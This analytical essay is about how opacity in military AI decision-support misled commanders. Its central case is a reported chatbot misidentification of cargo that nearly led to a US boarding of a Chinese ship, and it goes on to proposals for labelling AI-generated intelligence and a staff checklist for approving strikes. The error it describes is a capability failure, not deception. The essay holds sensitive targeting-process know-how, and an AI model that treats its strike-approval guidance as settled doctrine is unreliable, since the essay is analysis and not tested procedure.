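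The Hindustan Times and Ynetnews report that the chatbot itself merged the two kinds of intelligence, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it a mixture of both. An analyst who chose the documents could list them for a commander. If the software searched the databases itself, the commander would need a log of what it found, and the analyst might never have seen one.

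The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the result as "formatted like any other". The format made the output harder to read correctly. Most officers have some idea how far to trust an answer in a chat window, but in a standard report the same sentence looks like a judgment that a trained analyst reached and would defend. None of the four sources of opacity explains this problem, since even an officer with every clearance and a doctorate in machine learning would have seen the same format.

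It is unclear whether the report used the official terms for likelihood or described its sources. If it did, the format would have been even more misleading, because a language model can write "very likely" in the right place even if no one has estimated a probability.

When the report circulated, commanders treated it as accurate. They didn't know that its central claim rested on a chatbot's reading of a manifest. Circulation can also make one claim look like several. An officer who heard about the ship from two headquarters might have thought each had confirmed it separately, when both had read the same report.

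The late check supplied the missing sourcing, which suggests that people inside the military could find the facts, apparently quickly. Learning that the identification came from a chatbot and was wrong seems to have been enough to stop the boarding, without the chatbot's weights or an explanation of how it misread the manifest. Complexity is therefore an unlikely reason for the delay, though it may explain the original mistake.

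### What remains unknown about the episode

CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists several companies whose tools the Pentagon had arranged to use. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that the analyst used GenAI.mil. That portal is for unclassified work, so it seems unlikely to be the tool that drew on secret intercepts, unless the analyst broke the rules.

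The Hindustan Times quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is right, a government chatbot would be about as likely to make this mistake as a commercial one. But whether the chatbot was a government product would still matter to an investigator, who needs the record of the conversation and the exact version of the model, because either a company or the government might hold them.

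Nobody has said publicly what the commanders could see. They may have had access to the manifest and the intercepts but not asked for them, which calls for a habit of asking. They may have asked and been refused, which calls for a change in access. Or the report may have given them no reason to ask, which calls for a better report. According to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*, there is no information about which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation, and it is unclear whether the analyst knew of the error. The Maritime Executive, however, reports that the analyst missed it.

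Nearly all the coverage of the ship repeats CNN's report, which relied on unnamed sources, so ten articles provide roughly as much evidence as one. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to receive unrestricted access to the case. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. Inspectors could establish it by questioning the analyst and reading the intercepts. If a company ran the chatbot, they would probably need its records too.

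### The missing notice

The commanders would have benefited most from knowing that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and none of the four sources explains why they didn't. A commander with access to every compartment could have read the intercepts and might have noticed that they didn't support the claim, but the report would still not have mentioned a chatbot. The chatbot's maker could have published all its files without revealing how one analyst had used the product. A course in machine learning would not have helped, because the report looked normal. The model's complexity is irrelevant too, since anyone can understand the sentence "a chatbot identified the cargo".

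The analyst's lack of training may explain the omission, since a better-trained analyst might have mentioned the chatbot. But opacity is always opacity to someone, in this case the commander, and training the commander would not have added the missing sentence to the page. The analyst could also have hidden the chatbot on purpose, which would resemble Burrell's deliberate concealment, though nothing in the reporting suggests this. Even then, neither declassification nor a contract would have revealed the chatbot's use, because the state would not have restricted that fact and no company would have owned it.

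The four sources explain why someone who asks about a system can't get an answer. But a commander who doesn't know that a system was involved has no reason to ask. The remedy for this is to require anyone who knows that AI was used to pass that information on.

### Labels for AI-generated intelligence

Ynetnews reports that officials told CNN there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before the military acts on it. Different parts of the forces use different tools under different instructions. The intelligence agencies' 2024 standard on citing AI-generated material covers public and commercial data, but the cargo report also drew on intercepts. A general labeling rule would have to specify which uses of AI need a label and what information the label must contain.

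A plain "AI-assisted" label would do little. Suppose a headquarters receives 100 reports a day. Analysts used AI in 80 of them, mostly for spelling and layout, but in 5 of those 80 a chatbot supplied the main finding. If all 80 have the same label, an officer who checks every labeled report checks 16 times as many as necessary and will probably stop checking. Even a true label on the cargo report, such as "AI used for formatting", could have drawn attention away from the mistake.

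A label attached to a particular claim would be more useful. For the ship, it could have read, "A chatbot identified the cargo. No analyst has compared this with the manifest." The commander would then know where the claim came from and how to check it. The label would have to stay with the claim when someone copied the claim onto a briefing slide, and a second chatbot asked to tidy the text might delete the label. Software could record the use of AI automatically, but only in tools the military controls, so it would miss text that an analyst pasted from a public website.

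Readers may dismiss correct reports because they carry a label, and the West Point cadets already rejected correct advice in more than four trials in ten. Analysts who see this happen have a reason to leave the label off. They are also short of time. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news site whose account closely follows CNN's, reports that even some veteran officials who broadly support military AI think it has put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster.

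Readers can also ignore a warning. The senators' letter mentions a February strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 children and adults. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, CNN had earlier found that American commanders disregarded a warning that their intelligence was badly out of date. If so, a label giving the sourcing would have repeated what they already knew.

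The senators want standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, and analysts working without AI make errors too. A more modest rule would require a person to check any claim that could trigger an operation against the original evidence. Such a check would have had a good chance of catching the mistake before the report circulated.

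### When lifting one source changes nothing

Under the removal test, a source is responsible for a gap if lifting that source alone would close it. The test fails when two sources are each enough to hide the same fact. Suppose the launcher company gives its netting results to the army's test office on condition that nobody else sees them, and the office then places them in a classified compartment. If the army opens the compartment or the company waives the agreement, but not both, the commander still cannot see the results. Under the test, neither source is responsible, although together they are the whole explanation.

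Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough to produce it. In the usual example, two assassins fire fatal shots at the same moment, so the victim would have died even if only one had fired. This does not mean that neither killed him.

The staff can correct for this by also running the test in reverse. They imagine that all the barriers are gone and the commander can read the results, then imagine restoring each barrier by itself. Any barrier that hides the results again is a sufficient cause. In this case both barriers are sufficient, so the army has to lift both.

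The reverse test can also mislead when either of two sets of results would be enough. Suppose the commander wants only a rough idea of how the model performs under nets, which either the company's results or the army's own would give. The company keeps its results private, and the army has put its own in a classified compartment. If both restrictions were lifted, restoring vendor secrecy alone would leave the army's results available, and restoring classification alone would leave the company's, so neither counts as a cause under the reverse test. Both count under the ordinary removal test, since lifting either would help. The army can then choose the easier remedy, which is almost certainly to release its own results.

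A staff usually can't remove a source of opacity just to see what happens, but it can look for someone that source doesn't affect. A cleared analyst can show what classification hides, a company engineer can show what vendor secrecy hides, and an officer with technical training can show what untrained officers miss. When two sources act at once, there may be no one who is unaffected by both. If the two are classification and vendor secrecy, the army may have to get permission for the analyst and the engineer to work together before it learns what either source was hiding.

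When vendor secrecy and classification would each be enough to keep results hidden, the company and the army can also each blame the other. The company can truthfully claim that releasing its results would achieve nothing because the army would classify them, and the army can truthfully claim that the company would never agree to their release. Asking both at the same time makes these excuses harder to use. In July 2026 the American senator Elizabeth Warren did something similar over the Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies for classified systems. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026), she complained to the defence secretary that the department had given "virtually no details" of the contracts. She wrote to the chief executives of seven companies on the same day, according to MeriTalk. Her questions concerned limits on how the military may use the models, which matter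 more to the public than to a commander, but an army's test office could use the same tactic.

### Remedies that depend on one another

Some remedies don't help until others are in place. Suppose the army wants to know why its launcher model flagged a particular barn. Its specialists need to read the model's weights, which the licence forbids without the company's permission. The company agrees and offers an engineer, who can't see the satellite picture without a clearance. Once cleared, the engineer explains the result with a coloured map, which the commander can't interpret without training or an adviser. If the army pays for the permission, the clearance and the map but not for the training or adviser, the commander still won't know why the model flagged the barn.

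If negotiating permission takes four months, clearing the engineer takes six and the analysis takes one, doing them in sequence takes eleven months. Starting the negotiation and the clearance together cuts this to seven. The army should also ask first whether the analysis is likely to work. In the AuditBench experiment, tools that read a model's internals did no better than the best tool that worked from outside, so the permission might not be worth the time and effort of getting it.

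Calculating a single number can require several remedies. The share of launcher flags that are correct depends on the system's error rates and on an estimate of how many launchers there are. If the company holds the error rates and the estimate comes from classified intelligence, neither the company nor the intelligence staff can calculate that share alone.

The order matters for other reasons too. The army needs notice of updates before it spends money on tests, or it may test one version of the model and brief commanders on another. It needs a log of which reports the software reads before it opens a compartment, since without the log a commander cleared to read 300 reports still won't know which of them raised the score. It should also settle what counts as a launcher before it teaches officers to use the list.

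An investigation of the cargo report could run into the same difficulties, because the people best able to recognise the chatbot's fault may work for its maker and not be allowed to read the intercepts.

The commander can sometimes avoid the whole chain. A drone photograph might show what is inside the barn tonight, without anyone needing a licence, a clearance or a course. The army would still want to know why the model flagged the barn, because the model may flag others like it, but the commander wouldn't have to wait for the answer.

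### Remedies that do harm

Wider access to the report behind Site 2 could expose the agent. Disclosing an intercept endangers no particular person but can do similar damage, because an enemy who learns that someone is listening will change its radios or codes. The commander would then have one night's evidence but get no later reports from that source.

Demands on companies can also backfire. If a contract requires the launcher company to hand over every test result, the company has a reason to run fewer tests, or only those it expects to pass. The army can reduce this risk by specifying in the contract which tests to run, including tests with nets, snow and smoke, instead of asking for whatever results exist.

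Explanations and training courses can make people more confident without making them more accurate, and every request for information takes time. While the staff wait for a complete account of Site 2, the launcher may drive away or fire. A commander who waits until nothing is opaque will never act, and some of the resulting deaths will be on the commander's own side.

It is usually safest to ask for the smallest disclosure that answers the question. For nets, that is the error rate but not the test photographs.

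### Remedies by source and kind of understanding

The table shows what to try when a particular source denies a commander a particular kind of understanding.

| | Classification | Vendor secrecy | Lack of technical training | Model complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | A source description, or advance approval for commanders in the area | A contract that requires a log of the files the software used | Rarely the cause; write source notes in plain words | Run the model again without one report to see what it changed |
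| Design | A summary of the training data by a cleared evaluator | A contract that covers built-in instructions, categories and notice of changes | A briefing on what the system counts as a launcher | A readable model where one works as well |
| Limits | Test results for cleared commanders, and a sanitised warning for others | Results for each condition, or permission for the army to run its own tests | Exercises with realistic numbers of launchers | Tests in the conditions the unit expects, and caution outside them |
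| Reading the output | Rarely the cause; give the manual to everyone who sees the screen | The company's definitions of scores and its display threshold | A short course, and a screen that shows counts | A comparison of past scores with what was actually there |
| Reasons | Cleared specialists who can see the same inputs as the model | Permission to examine the weights | An adviser who can interpret an explanation | A readable model where one works as well; otherwise independent evidence about the site |

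The army can train its own officers without asking anyone, but most remedies for secrecy need the agreement of an agency or a company. Most remedies for complexity measure what the model does, replace it or check its answers by other means, without explaining how it works.

If the army can afford only a few of these remedies, it should start with those that show where the model's information comes from and what its limits are, because the decision to approve a strike most often depends on these. Remedies that help users read the output usually cost less, so the army could begin them the same week. Remedies that explain the model's design and the reasons for its outputs can wait, unless testers suspect that the model is getting the right answers by accident.

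### Questions for diagnosing a gap

A staff that notices a gap could work through these questions in order:

1. Did software produce this, and which part? The scores on the launcher list clearly come from the model. Under Site 5 is a sentence, "probable resupply activity", that looks like the analyst's. The analyst explains that the chat assistant wrote it, so an officer opens the report it cites.
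2. Would the answer change what the commander does tonight? The commander will send a drone to Sites 4 and 7 whatever the reason for the difference between their scores. That question can go to the testers. The questions about Sites 2 and 9 can't wait.
3. Which kind of understanding is missing? "How good is Site 2?" could be a question about the age of the sighting or about the meaning of 0.88. The agency that produced the report can answer the first, and the manual the second.
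4. Does someone in the army already have the answer and the right to pass it on? The army's test office has measured its own model under nets, and the commander is cleared for the result. One message may settle the question about Site 9.
5. Would a trained officer with the same screen and papers know? If so, the cause is lack of training. The officer next door can explain the 0.91 beside Site 1.
6. Does the state hold the answer under a restriction? For Site 2 it does. The staff ask the originating agency for the date, the number of sources and how directly they saw the site, without asking who they are.
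7. Does the company hold the answer? If the army had never tested the model under nets, the company's results would be the next place to look. The staff would check the contract before asking, in case the company already owes them the results.
8. If that barrier went, would another remain? The army might classify the company's netting results on arrival. The staff therefore ask the company for the results and the classification officer for permission to use them at the same time.
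9. Has anyone ever found out? Nobody knows why Site 4 outscored Site 7, so the question goes to the testers along with similar pictures. If they can't find a reason either, the army can still measure how often the model is wrong about such sites.

The quickest questions come first. Showing the screen to a trained colleague takes minutes, while an originator may take 24 hours to answer even an urgent request. Complexity comes last because the staff have to rule out the other sources first. In the cargo ship case, the first question, how the report's main claim came about, might have been enough. If someone had asked the analyst, the chatbot would probably have come up before any aircraft took off.

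At 72 seconds a site, the staff have less than 15 minutes for a list of twelve sites, which is too little time to ask nine questions about each. But the questions about training, the company's files and what anyone has ever found out about the software apply to every site, so the staff can answer most of them before the first list arrives. On the night, they mainly need to establish who or what wrote each claim, whether it matters to the decision, and how old and reliable the evidence is.

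Some answers will still arrive too late. If the missing fact concerns sourcing or limits, the commander can assume the worse answer, treating Site 2 as an old, unconfirmed sighting and Site 9 as if the software had not flagged it. But waiting is also risky, and if other intelligence suggests that a launcher near Site 2 will fire within the hour, the commander may strike on the old sighting anyway. In that case, the staff should record that the sighting was four days old when the commander approved the strike.
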